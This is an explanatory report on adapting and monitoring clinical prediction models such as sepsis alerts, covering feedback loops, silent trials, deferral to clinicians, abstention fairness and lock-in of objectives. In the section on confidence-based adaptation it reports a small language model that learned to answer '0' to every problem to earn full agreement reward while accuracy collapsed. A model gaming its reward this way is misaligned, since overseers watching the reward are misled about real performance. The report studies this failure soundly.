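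That fall in specificity is a 39% relative loss, the top of the 9% to 39% range reported in ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a summary of the final journal article. Prevention may not explain the whole loss, because Vaid and colleagues also assumed, to represent neglect, that 1% of patients whom the model correctly rated as low-risk died. If 10% of patients would normally die, this assumption adds about 0.4 deaths per 100 patients, while the alerts prevent about 0.45. The extra deaths are scattered among low-risk patients, so it is hard to catch 90% of deaths without a very low threshold, and that alone reduces specificity.

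One model's alerts can also contaminate the training data of another. In a second scenario, a hospital used a model that predicts kidney injury and later trained its first model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. When half of the kidney model's correct alerts prevented the injury, 185 of those deaths no longer appeared in the data. The death model's specificity was then 0.54, compared with 0.63 when trained on unaffected records.

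Other predictions come true because staff act on them. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a patient with severe lung failure after a stem cell transplant. A model gives the patient a 9% chance of survival. The hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood, for patients with at least a 10% chance, so the patient doesn't get it and dies. After retraining on such deaths, the model predicts even lower survival for the next patient with the same history. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a high predicted risk of death leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment.

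*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated this kind of feedback with records of 31,269 intensive care patients in Boston. The simulation assumed that a patient wrongly predicted to die would receive palliative care and die. When predictions had no effect on outcomes, a model updated every year clearly outperformed a fixed model trained on data from 1996 and 1997, but with feedback, it did worse than the fixed model.

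Monitoring the AUROC would have missed the problem in one of their tests. Over 50 updates, a logistic regression model's AUROC stayed stable while the share of survivors it predicted would die kept rising from 20%. The updates raised the predicted risk for patients in general but barely changed how they ranked by risk.

The simulation was deliberately pessimistic, since real doctors don't follow every prediction and many patients survive a wrong one. When the simulated doctors sometimes relied on their own judgement instead, false alarms increased much more slowly.

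In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), Adam, Chang and colleagues also tested ways to limit the damage. Large neural networks deteriorated faster than logistic regression because they could fit the false labels more closely. Setting the threshold so that 9% of survivors triggered an alert, instead of 19%, gave better long-run results. Frequent updates did little extra harm if the training data still included all the old records, but considerable harm if each update dropped the oldest ones.

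This complicates the earlier advice on retraining. In the Western Australian admission study, updates that kept all earlier visits seemed to give recent changes too little weight. But when a model's alerts affect outcomes, the oldest records, though out of date, may be the only ones the model hasn't influenced, because they predate its deployment. A hospital that discards them would then have no protection against that influence when it retrains.

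In the 2022 simulations by Adam and colleagues, the most effective remedy was to leave every flagged patient out of the retraining data. Vaid and colleagues tried a similar remedy, excluding patients whose care a prediction had changed, but it only partly worked. One possible reason for the difference is that Adam and colleagues allowed false labels only among flagged patients, so excluding those patients removed every false label. In Vaid's simulation, deaths from neglect occurred among unflagged patients, who stayed in the data.

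Excluding flagged patients also removes the cases that matter most. If a hospital alerts staff when a patient's predicted risk reaches 20%, the remaining data contain only patients below 20%, so the model has to extrapolate to a patient at 40%.

### Silent running and withheld alerts

The most direct way to get clean outcomes is to hide the model's scores from staff. Doing this before launch, in a silent trial, takes little except time and gives the hospital a reference set of outcomes that the model couldn't have affected. The reference gradually goes out of date as the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. It also depends on no other alert affecting the same patients, an assumption that Vaid's kidney example shows can be wrong. Adam and colleagues point out that a silent trial can't show how a model will degrade when it learns from outcomes it has influenced, because the model has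 no influence during the trial.

Once staff rely on a model, hiding its alerts during a silent test can harm patients. In the example of the 100 patients, 25 of every 100 who go through a silent period have preventable sepsis. Wong and colleagues thought it would be ideal to test both Epic models silently at the same time, but said this wasn't feasible because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

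A hospital can reduce this harm by withholding only some alerts, chosen at random. Patients with and without alerts should then be otherwise alike, so the outcomes of those without alerts show what happens when staff don't receive one. To estimate the 40% risk to within about 10 percentage points, the hospital would have to withhold alerts for roughly 92 patients, and about 23 of them would develop sepsis that an alert could have prevented.

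Ansari and colleagues describe this as a perpetual or recurring randomised trial, and they think it becomes harder to justify as the model becomes part of standard care. Adam and colleagues (2020) add that doctors may stop trusting a system that treats two similar patients differently. Both objections are serious, but neither rules out a short trial when the benefit of the alerts is uncertain. Such trials are possible in practice, since Wong and colleagues cite a randomised trial of a sepsis warning system in an emergency department, published in 2022.

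Randomisation also works only if the alerts don't affect patients in the group without them. A nurse who has learned from months of alerts to look for a certain pattern may act on it when no alert appears. The hospital would then underestimate both the untreated risk and the model's benefit.

### Causal adjustment

Instead of withholding alerts, analysts can estimate how many cases treatment prevented and add them back. One way is to include treatment as an input to the model, an approach Ansari and colleagues trace to Lenert and coauthors. This can fail because doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, so an ordinary model may learn that treatment goes with higher risk, in which case the correction goes in the wrong direction.

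Ansari and colleagues' method estimates the effect of treatment separately. It uses two formulas, in which effects are changes in the probability of the outcome and are negative when treatment helps:

model's effect = (effect of treatment × share treated) after deployment − (effect of treatment × share treated) before deployment

risk among flagged patients without the model = recorded risk among them − model's effect / share flagged

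Suppose the hospital has 1,000 patients, including the 100 flagged ones. Before deployment, none of those 100 would have received early treatment. Now all of them do, and treatment lowers their risk by an average of 25 percentage points. Averaged over all 1,000 patients, the model's effect is −0.25 × 0.10 = −0.025. The corrected risk for flagged patients is 0.15 + 0.025 / 0.10 = 0.40, the original 40%.

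The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect. If doctors treat the sickest patients first, based on signs that aren't in the record, treatment will look less effective than it is. Researchers call this unmeasured confounding, and the hospital can't tell from its data whether it is present. Estimating the effect at 15 points instead of 25 gives a corrected risk of 30%. The error shrinks when the model adds few treatments relative to its alerts. For example, if an intensive care unit is always full, alerts may change which patients get a bed without changing how many do.

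Ansari and colleagues tested the method on a million simulated patients and 100 simulated clinicians. When the model raised the treatment rate by 16 percentage points, the recorded sensitivity was off by about 40%, and the recorded share of alerts that were correct was off by about 65%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true ones. In every scenario, however, the simulated clinicians gave no weight to information unavailable to the model. This left out the main source of confounding, so the simulation shows that the formulas work when their central assumption holds.

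The method isn't ready for a model like Epic's. The method allows only one prediction per patient, not a series of updated scores, and it assumes that predictions affect care only through alerts. A deeper problem is that a patient who never receives antibiotics can't meet the sepsis criteria that Wong and colleagues used, so an estimate of how many patients would have been *recorded* as septic without treatment would be zero by definition.

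### Chart review

Wong and colleagues call manual review by physicians the criterion standard for identifying sepsis. A reviewer can decide that a patient who received antibiotics after an alert had heart failure and no infection, or that an untreated patient had sepsis. Review therefore corrects false sepsis labels that result from alerts and finds some cases that the automated definition misses.

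Reviewing charts takes physicians' time, especially when they are looking for missed cases. At Michigan, about 2% of patients who stayed below the study's alert threshold had recorded sepsis, so a random sample of 500 of their charts would contain only about 10 such cases. Reviewing only flagged patients would take less time but would find none of the missed cases.

Chart review also assumes that reviewers can judge a case independently of the alert and the treatment that followed. Reviewers can easily be kept from seeing the alert, but the antibiotics are difficult to hide because they are part of the evidence. Adam and colleagues (2022) suggest that, for a random sample of patients, doctors record their opinion before they see a prediction and again immediately afterwards. This would measure how much the model influences them, but it would add work during care.

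A reviewer can't tell from a patient's chart whether early antibiotics prevented sepsis. A patient who recovered without organ failure could be one of the 25 whom treatment saved or one of the 60 who were never going to develop sepsis. To distinguish these groups, the hospital needs data from withheld alerts or a credible estimate of the treatment's effect. Until it has one of them, it shouldn't let an automatic update lower the predicted risk of patients whose alerts led to treatment. Following that rule requires records of which patients had alerts and how staff responded. Vaid and colleagues warn that without such records, the model's true effect on care may be impossible to measure.

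## When does deferring cost less than acting or adapting?

A hospital that can't yet trust its recorded outcomes still has to decide what its sepsis model should do with the next patient. Deferring the case to a clinician helps only if the clinician would do better than the model and the hospital can bear the added burden.

### The expected cost of each response

Suppose a missed case of sepsis carries a loss of 20 and a false alarm a loss of 1. After the environment changes, a certain score could mean either a 2% or a 20% risk of sepsis. The two are equally likely, so the average risk is 11%. The system can stay silent, alert staff, defer to a clinician (with a loss of 0.3 for the review), or adapt by estimating which risk is right and acting on it. The clinician wrongly treats 10% of patients without sepsis.

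| Response | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0.11 × 20 | 2.20 |
| Alert | 0.89 × 1 | 0.89 |
| Defer to a clinician who misses 20% of cases | 0.3 + (0.11 × 0.20 × 20) + (0.89 × 0.10 × 1) | 0.83 |
| Defer to an overloaded clinician who misses 30% | 0.3 + (0.11 × 0.30 × 20) + (0.89 × 0.10 × 1) | 1.05 |
| Adapt, always choosing the right risk | ½ × (0.02 × 20) + ½ × (0.80 × 1) | 0.60 |
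| Adapt, always choosing the wrong risk | ½ × (0.98 × 1) + ½ × (0.20 × 20) | 2.49 |

The last two rows follow from the costs. An alert is worthwhile when 20 × risk is greater than 1 − risk, which is true of any risk above 1/21, or 4.8%. An adapted system should therefore alert at 20% and stay silent at 2%. If it identifies the right risk with probability *a*, its expected cost is

0.60a + 2.49(1 − a) = 2.49 − 1.89a

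This is lower than 0.83 only if *a* is above about 88%. If only the overloaded reviewer is available, the best alternative to adapting is alerting, and adapting is better than alerting once *a* is above about 85%.

Those figures are for a system that is equally likely to make either mistake. Staying silent when the risk is 20% adds 3.2 to the cost, while alerting when it is 2% adds 0.58. To beat the better reviewer, a system whose only mistakes were unnecessary alerts would need to be right 61% of the time, and one whose only mistakes were missed alerts would need to be right 93% of the time.

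The case for deferring is also fragile. If the clinician misses a share *m* of sepsis cases and wrongly treats a share *f* of other patients, deferring costs

0.3 + 2.2m + 0.89f

With *f* at 10%, deferring beats alerting only if the clinician misses fewer than 23% of cases. With *m* at 20%, it does so only if the review costs no more than 0.36. A higher cost per miss weakens the case for deferring, because the clinician misses some cases and an alert misses none. Above a cost of about 23 per miss, alerting is cheaper even with the better reviewer.

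The comparison assumes that staff treat every patient who triggers an alert. In practice, an alert, like a deferral, prompts a clinician to look at the patient, so the two may differ mainly in the message on the screen and its urgency.

Deferring can also make later adaptation safer. Suppose the hospital learns the outcomes of 30 similar patients and adopts the 20% figure if at least three had sepsis. It would choose the right risk about 97% of the time, and the expected loss for later patients would fall to about 0.68. But if the reviewers' early treatment prevents sepsis, too few cases will be counted, and the hospital could wrongly settle on 2%.

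### How people decide on deferred cases

A clinician's usual accuracy is a poor estimate of *m* and *f*, because a system defers the cases it finds hard, and people may find them hard too. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied this by asking people whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Individual volunteers had been right about 96% of the time on a general set of these images. When 198 paid participants judged images that a model had deferred, without any message from the system, they were right 58.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

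Part of that gap may come from using different people, and the researchers chose the deferred images so that the model was wrong on half of them. But people also did worse on the images the model got wrong. Without seeing the model's prediction, participants were right on 50.5% of those images, compared with 66.3% of the images the model had classified correctly.

Telling participants only that the model had deferred raised their accuracy to 61.9%, perhaps because they concentrated harder. Showing them the model's prediction lowered accuracy overall. On images the model got wrong, participants who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, worse than guessing.

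Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output, is the best argument for withholding a doubtful prediction instead of showing it with a warning. It can affect what people do even when their own assessment is right. In a simulated breast imaging task, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that trainee doctors who had assigned the correct diagnostic category still changed the patient's management to follow a wrong AI estimate in 19.4% of cases.

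Withholding the prediction doesn't return people to their normal behaviour, though. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, based on real hospital records. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these, or none. Some clinicians saw all of the model's predictions. For others, the system replaced its wrong predictions, and a few right ones, with the message "the model defers to you". The table covers only the conditions on which the system would have deferred:

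| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferring eliminated almost all of the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra misses. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, although everyone in that group had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. The diagnoses the system did display may also have come to mind more easily.

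An 11-point rise in misses would reverse the earlier comparison, because the loss from deferring would increase from 0.83 to 1.07, above the 0.89 for alerting. The study was an online survey about a different illness, so the 11-point figure may not apply to sepsis wards. Experience with such tools may also reduce the effect. Misses rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used one and by only 2 points among those who had, but the experienced group also contained more physicians, and the study was too small to compare the groups formally.

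Clinicians may be even more likely to feel reassured when the system gives no message at all, as with COMPOSER's indeterminate cases. If nobody reviews such a case, deferring has the same cost in the example as staying silent, 2.20, or less if ordinary care sometimes catches the problem.

### The workload on a 20-bed unit

A full 20-bed unit with hourly predictions produces 20 × 24 = 480 predictions a day. At COMPOSER's rates for intensive care patients without sepsis, roughly a quarter of these, or about 120 to 130 a day, would be indeterminate. At the false alarm rate that Shashikumar and colleagues measured in intensive care at the outside hospital, the unit would have about 21 false alarms a day. Sending every indeterminate prediction to a person would therefore cause about six times as many interruptions as the false alarms.

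If each review took five minutes, the unit would need more than ten hours of a clinician's time every day. Reviewing each patient at most once per 12-hour shift would cut this to 40 reviews, or a little over three hours, but a patient whose condition changed soon after a review might wait most of a shift for the next one. A hospital could also have a language model review some cases, as Shashikumar and colleagues did with uncertain scores. This saves staff time, but the language model's errors then replace the clinician's in the cost formula.

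Distribution shift increases the workload for expert reviewers. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested a model on images of the digestive tract at a different resolution from its training images. Its accuracy was 68.3% when it answered every case and 85.2% when it answered only the 25% it was most certain about. Experts would have had to review the other three-quarters, which contained most of the abnormal findings. The model caught only 61% of the abnormal cases among those it answered.

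Reviewers who handle deferred cases usually have to answer ordinary alerts too. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Epic's second sepsis model, which ran silently and without local tuning at three hospitals near Boston. The model produced six false alerts for every true one when each hospital stay was counted once, and 24 when each prediction was counted separately. In the example's units, six false alarms do less harm than the miss they prevent, while 24 do more. Whether alerting is worthwhile therefore depends on whether staff have to deal with a false alarm once per patient or again with each alert.

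Staff who get too many alerts stop paying attention to them (alert fatigue), so hospitals often mute repeat alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think early false alarms muted later alerts for patients who were about to develop sepsis.

Abstention might reduce this fatigue by reducing the amount of advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave people a series of personal finance decisions and an AI adviser that either always gave advice or sometimes abstained. The abstentions were random, and both groups received advice of the same quality. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice they received if their adviser sometimes abstained, apparently because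 they had less advice to weigh against their own judgement. Their acceptance also declined less over time. Abstention tended to lower acceptance among people with little confidence in their expertise.

This suggests that in a hospital the same policy could help a senior doctor but unsettle a new nurse, although the experiment measured perceived expertise and involved no patients. The benefit also depends on abstentions not creating extra work, as they would if each one required a review.

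### Learning to defer

Chow's rule charges the same amount for every deferral, whoever receives the case. In learning to defer, a system also learns from a person's past decisions where that person tends to go wrong. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, define the loss of the whole team as

L = E[classifier's loss × (1 − r(x)) + expert's loss × r(x)]

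where r(x) is 1 if the system defers case *x* and 0 if it answers. The expert's loss can include a charge *c* for the consultation. If all errors are equally bad, the best rule is to defer when

P(expert is right on x) − c ≥ P(model is right on x)

With *c* at 0.05, a system that is 70% likely to be right should answer if the expert is only 60% likely to be right, but one that is 90% likely to be right should defer if the expert is 98% likely to be right. A fixed confidence threshold of 0.8 would wrongly make the first system defer and the second answer.

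Mozannar and Sontag show that training a model first, then deciding when to defer by comparing its estimated confidence with the expert's, can fail if the model is too simple to handle every case. In their example, the expert classifies the larger of two groups of patients perfectly, while a simple model trained on both groups fits neither. The best team would have the model specialise in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert, but the model can learn this only if its training takes the expert into account.

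Their method therefore treats "defer" as an additional class and trains both parts together with the loss

−log p(true class) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log p(defer)

The first term rewards the model for a correct prediction, and the second rewards it for deferring only on cases the expert got right. The expert may have information that the model lacks, such as how the patient looks, and the method can learn where that information helps without having access to it.

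All of this assumes that the expert's accuracy doesn't depend on which cases the system defers. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to doubt that. Three standard deferral methods, set to defer 10% of chest X-rays, deferred 38% to 48% of the X-rays in the rare class, which made up about 3% of the training data. The reviewer can therefore see a very different mix of cases from the original one. The researchers then asked 226 people to classify galaxies as smooth or not smooth. People correctly classified 72% of the smooth galaxies when these made up half of the images, but only 62% when they made up 90%.

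A possible explanation is that people who have given the same answer many times in a row begin to doubt it and switch. But research on airport screening and mammography suggests that screeners there tend to make the opposite error and miss the *rare* class. The direction of the error may depend on the task and on what reviewers expect to see, so a hospital should measure *m* and *f* on the cases its system defers. Telling reviewers what mix to expect may also help.

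Reviewers' accuracy also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. In the cost example, an 11-point rise in wrongly treated patients would raise the cost of deferring from 0.83 to 0.93, so deferring could be the best choice at eight o'clock but a poor one by noon.

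*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) includes reviewer fatigue in the deferral rule. The system counts the cases it has sent to the reviewer, whose accuracy first rises with practice and then falls with fatigue. Each deferral therefore adds to the fatigue that makes the reviewer less reliable on later cases. The system learns to defer the cases where a person helps most, within upper and lower limits on the number of deferrals. It was more accurate than earlier methods at the same coverage, but the reviewers were simulated and never recovered during a session. They also tired only from deferred cases, whereas a nurse on a busy ward tires from other work too.

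### When the reviewer faces new conditions too

In a new environment, the deferral rule can rely on wrong estimates of both the system's accuracy and the person's. If the system estimated a doctor's accuracy from cases with an old troponin test, that estimate may not hold for the new one. She may also overestimate the risk of a heart attack for the same reason the system does. Clinicians in April 2020 had little more experience of COVID-19 than any model did. Deferring is more likely to help when the person can get information the system can't, for example by examining the patient or calling the laboratory.

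A system could learn how well reviewers are doing from their recent results. Mou and colleagues' method gives the deferral rule the time of day or position in the sequence, and whether the expert was right on the most recent case with a known result. On chest X-rays, with a simulated radiologist who tired during each working day, it raised the team's average AUROC from 0.792 to 0.837. The researchers had exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to compare. When they tested everyday images using three annotators' real recorded answers, accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, although the smallest gain could be due to chance.

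Most of the benefit came from learning a regular schedule of the expert's fatigue in advance. Withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers reduced performance on the image task by at most 0.36 points. When the expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly by 15 points, feedback improved performance by up to 0.58 points. A learned schedule may not apply in an unfamiliar environment, and these results give little reason to expect feedback alone to make up for that. The experiments also kept the task unchanged, so they didn't test what happens when the model and the expert get worse at the same time.

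The system also sees an expert's results only on the cases it defers. Once it rates a reviewer as unreliable, it may send her so few cases that it never detects that she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case just to check. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies a harder version of the problem, in which the experts' availability changes as well as their accuracy. In its most difficult simulation, an expert can drift between perfect answers and random ones.

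### Unequal effects on groups

A rise in average accuracy can also hide how unevenly abstention helps different groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested models on five datasets of images and text. Abstaining on uncertain cases raised average accuracy on all five, but it helped groups with high accuracy most. On one language task, abstaining on half of all cases raised accuracy from 77% to 95% in the second-worst group, but only from 65% to 75% in the worst. When the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of faces, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model abstained more.

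To explain this, Jones and colleagues give each prediction a margin, which is the model's confidence if the prediction is right and minus that confidence if it is wrong. Abstention removes the predictions with margins near zero. Suppose margins in three groups follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and the model abstains whenever its confidence is below 1:

| Average margin in the group | Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy with abstention | Share of cases answered |
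|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

The gap between the top two groups grows from 24 to 27 points. In the bottom group, most of the confident predictions are wrong, so removing the uncertain predictions leaves a higher share of errors. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad family of symmetric distributions, raising the confidence threshold improves accuracy in a group that starts above 50% and lowers it in one that starts below.

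Confident errors often come from shortcuts. Doctors commonly treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube in an X-ray instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, including the undiagnosed patients a hospital most needs to find. If the model is confident that such a patient has no fluid, it won't defer the case. Sepsis models also perform better for some groups than others, even before abstention is added. Tuttle and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.87 for patients under 34 and 0.75 for those over 69, although they didn't test abstention.

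As a remedy, Jones and colleagues reduced the gaps between groups before letting models abstain. They trained the models to minimise the loss in whichever group was doing worst, a method called group distributionally robust optimisation. Abstention then raised accuracy in the worst group on all five datasets, though small gaps remained on two. The method requires developers to know each training example's group, but hospitals may not record the groups that matter, such as whether an X-ray shows a tube.

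*Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention*, by Casacuberta and Kanade, gives an algorithm for choosing when a model should abstain. It starts with a calibrated model whose average error is close to zero in every group on a list, where the groups may overlap. It then chooses when to abstain so that the model is accurate when it answers and abstains in each group no more often than the best comparable classifier would, up to a small error. This limit on abstentions prevents a model from achieving high accuracy in a group by refusing to answer most of its cases. The algorithm can also penalize abstaining more heavily when a patient turns out to have the disease.

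The tests of this algorithm used synthetic data, and its guarantee applies to the population that supplied the training data. After a shift, a hospital would need new outcomes from each group to check that the average error is still close to zero, and these would take longest to collect for the smallest groups. Equal accuracy on answered cases also doesn't make the whole system fair, because patients in a group with more deferrals depend more on the reviewer and may wait longer for a decision. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) trained the model to account for the reviewer's decisions. When the simulated reviewer was accurate, this gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness than a model that abstained without accounting for the reviewer.

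## What objectives and values does adaptation fix in place?

How well a system serves different groups depends partly on choices that a hospital makes, often without noticing, when it lets a model adapt. Every update relies on an objective, a definition of a case and some view of how many false alarms a missed case is worth. Lock-in happens when an update makes such a choice persist without anyone deciding that it should. The argument that adaptation tends to produce lock-in has four steps:

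1. Every update needs a criterion, a measurable quantity that determines which change the system makes.
2. Any criterion gives more weight to some outcomes or people than to others.
3. In a new environment, the criterion can come apart from the purpose people chose it for.
4. Monitoring the system by the same criterion will not reveal this.

Adapting without a criterion is hard. Even re-estimating the mean and standard deviation of a network's features assumes that the features should have the same average and spread as before. A committee that approves updates by hand also uses criteria, but its members can notice when one no longer makes sense.

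A criterion for choosing updates favours some people over others only when there is a trade-off between them. If a laboratory starts reporting results in different units and an update converts them back, predictions improve for everyone, and any sensible criterion would select that update. A criterion can also still serve its purpose in a new environment. For example, confidence and accuracy rise together on many corrupted images, so a criterion that rewards confidence can still improve accuracy there.

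A frozen model also preserves old choices, because it can't reflect new values. The University of Birmingham's *Mind the gap* summarises an argument by Sylvie Delacroix, a professor of law and ethics, that changing social values raise questions about how people design predictive algorithms. But adaptation adds two risks. It moves the model closer to its existing criterion, sometimes in a way that is hard to undo. It can also make the model look up to date, so a hospital that recalibrates every month may see little reason to ask whether the model still predicts the right outcome.

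### Confidence in place of correctness

Methods such as Tent reduce entropy, so their surrogate objective is the model's confidence. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, ran DeYO five times on the same blurred images, changing only the random seed. The final entropy stayed between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy had an accuracy of 34.6%, more than 10 points below the best. Many different sets of parameters make a model confident, and entropy can't distinguish the accurate ones.

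Their remedy is to adapt several copies of the model, train the copies to differ from one another and combine their predictions. This improved accuracy by 2 to 3% when images arrived one at a time. An operator could also treat disagreement between the copies as a reason to defer, although copies of one model can make the same mistake.

Confidence may be an even weaker guide for models that answer open questions about images. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that one such model's confidence was only weakly related to whether its answers were right. It also points out that these questions share no classes for the model to learn, so confidence that the answer to one multiple-choice question is "A" is no evidence about "A" on the next.

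For language models, TTRL's surrogate is agreement among the model's own answers. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a problem 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, and each round of training doubles the odds of the majority answer. The odds of the wrong answer start at 1.5 to 1 and reach 48 to 1 after five rounds. After ten rounds, they are 1,536 to 1, and 64 samples would include the right answer only about 4% of the time.

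By then, even a perfect checker would usually have no right answer to select. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that adding a reward for variety can keep the right answer among the samples. But if that reward treats all answers alike, it doesn't change their order of probability, so it can't correct a wrong majority.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a small language model answered "0" to every problem after 846 training steps on science questions. Asked how much sucrose a solution needed, it worked out the correct 68.4 grams and then gave 0 as its final answer. It received the full reward because all of its sampled answers agreed.

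In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the reward rose suddenly just as accuracy on separate test questions collapsed, so anyone who monitored only the reward would have thought the training was succeeding. This partly supports the argument's claim about monitoring, but also shows it is too strong, because such a sudden improvement is itself suspicious. The model also moved sharply away from its original version at the same time, which an operator can measure without labels. The five DeYO runs gave no comparable warning, because all five had similar entropy and were similarly far from the original model.

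Training on a surrogate can still be useful. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding confidence or agreement strengthens a model's existing preferences. With every such method they tested, accuracy rose at first and later fell. Training on a small set of test problems avoided this decline, even when all the initial majority answers were wrong.

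*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why wrong votes can do little harm. If the errors across a batch of problems have nothing in common, they may largely cancel out when the model learns from the whole batch. The paper also says that researchers have not settled when label-free training works. Until they know more, adapting a system briefly, with a fixed end, is easier to defend than letting it keep learning from its own answers.

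### Three definitions of sepsis

Recalibrating on recorded outcomes avoids using confidence as a surrogate, but someone has to define the outcome. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues measured how much the definition matters in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). They ran the second Epic model silently at Mass General Brigham, a health system with nine hospitals, from March to August 2024. They had trained it on about 250,000 of the system's earlier encounters, using the Sepsis-3 definition. They then scored its predictions on 198,494 new encounters against three definitions in common use:

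| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | AUPRC | Correct alerts | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 0.24 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | US hospital quality reports | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 0.16 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 0.11 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, summarises the share of alerts that are correct (the precision) across all thresholds. The last two columns give results at thresholds that balance catching cases against raising false alarms.

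For the same patients, the loosest definition gives more than twice as many sepsis cases as the strictest. The model does best on SEP-1 by AUROC, but on Sepsis-3, the definition used in training, by precision. However, a random model's AUPRC equals the share of encounters with sepsis, so rarer outcomes give lower values. The model's AUPRC was about 8 times the random level for Sepsis-3, 13 times for SEP-1 and 6 times for Adult Sepsis Event.

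None of the three sepsis definitions is simply correct. Dutta and colleagues explain that the infection criteria in Sepsis-3 catch more true infections than those in Adult Sepsis Event but also include more patients without an infection. A ward that wants early warnings might prefer Sepsis-3, while a hospital worried about unnecessary antibiotics might prefer the stricter Adult Sepsis Event criteria. Regulation can also keep an old choice in place, since US hospitals still have to report by SEP-1, which uses older criteria.

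Changing the definition of sepsis can change who triggers an alert. Suppose a model is well calibrated for Sepsis-3 and a hospital recalibrates its intercept to SEP-1 cases. This multiplies every patient's predicted odds by about 0.4, lowering the average predicted risk from 2.9% to 1.2%. A patient whose predicted risk was 10% now has a predicted risk of about 4% and no longer triggers an alert at a threshold of 6%.

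A system that recalibrates automatically keeps using the definition of sepsis its developers programmed into it. Checks that use the same labels will show good calibration after each update, even if clinicians have come to mean something else by sepsis. Scoring the same predictions against a second definition, as Dutta and colleagues did, would expose the difference.

### How many false alarms a missed case is worth

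An alert threshold implies a judgement about the two kinds of error. As in the earlier cost comparison, an alert is worthwhile when the expected cost of a miss exceeds that of a false alarm. At the threshold *t*, the two are equal, so

cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm = (1 − t) / t

A hospital that alerts at a 10% risk therefore treats one missed case as equal to nine false alarms.

Suppose the system instead always alerts on the 5% of patients with the highest risk, which keeps the workload steady. At first, the risk at the cut-off is 10%, so the rule treats one missed case as being as bad as nine false alarms. Then an outbreak raises the risk at the cut-off to 20%, and the rule treats a missed case as being only as bad as four. The software still follows its rule, but nobody has decided that a missed case should matter less.

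The change affects which patients trigger alerts. Suppose that during the outbreak, 60 of the hospital's 1,000 patients have risks between 10% and 20%, with an average of 14%. Alerting on them would find about 8.4 cases and raise about 52 false alarms. If a missed case counts nine times as much as a false alarm, the missed cases outweigh the false alarms (76 to 52), so the system alerts on these patients. If it counts only four times as much, the false alarms outweigh the missed cases (52 to 34), so the system doesn't.

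Keeping the threshold at 10% would protect patients, but staff would have 60 more alerts to answer. When risks rise, no rule can keep both the workload and the value placed on a missed case constant. If a hospital is short of nurses, it may be sensible to treat a missed case as only four times as bad as a false alarm, but the people responsible should know they are making that change.

Another common rule sets the threshold to maximize the sum of sensitivity and specificity. Alerting on a patient with risk *r* raises sensitivity in proportion to *r*/*q* and lowers specificity in proportion to (1 − *r*)/(1 − *q*), where *q* is the prevalence. The gain and the loss are equal when *r* = *q*, so for a perfectly calibrated model the rule sets the threshold at the prevalence. If sepsis prevalence tripled from 5% to 15% and the system reapplied the rule, a missed case would count as much as fewer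 than six false alarms, down from 19.

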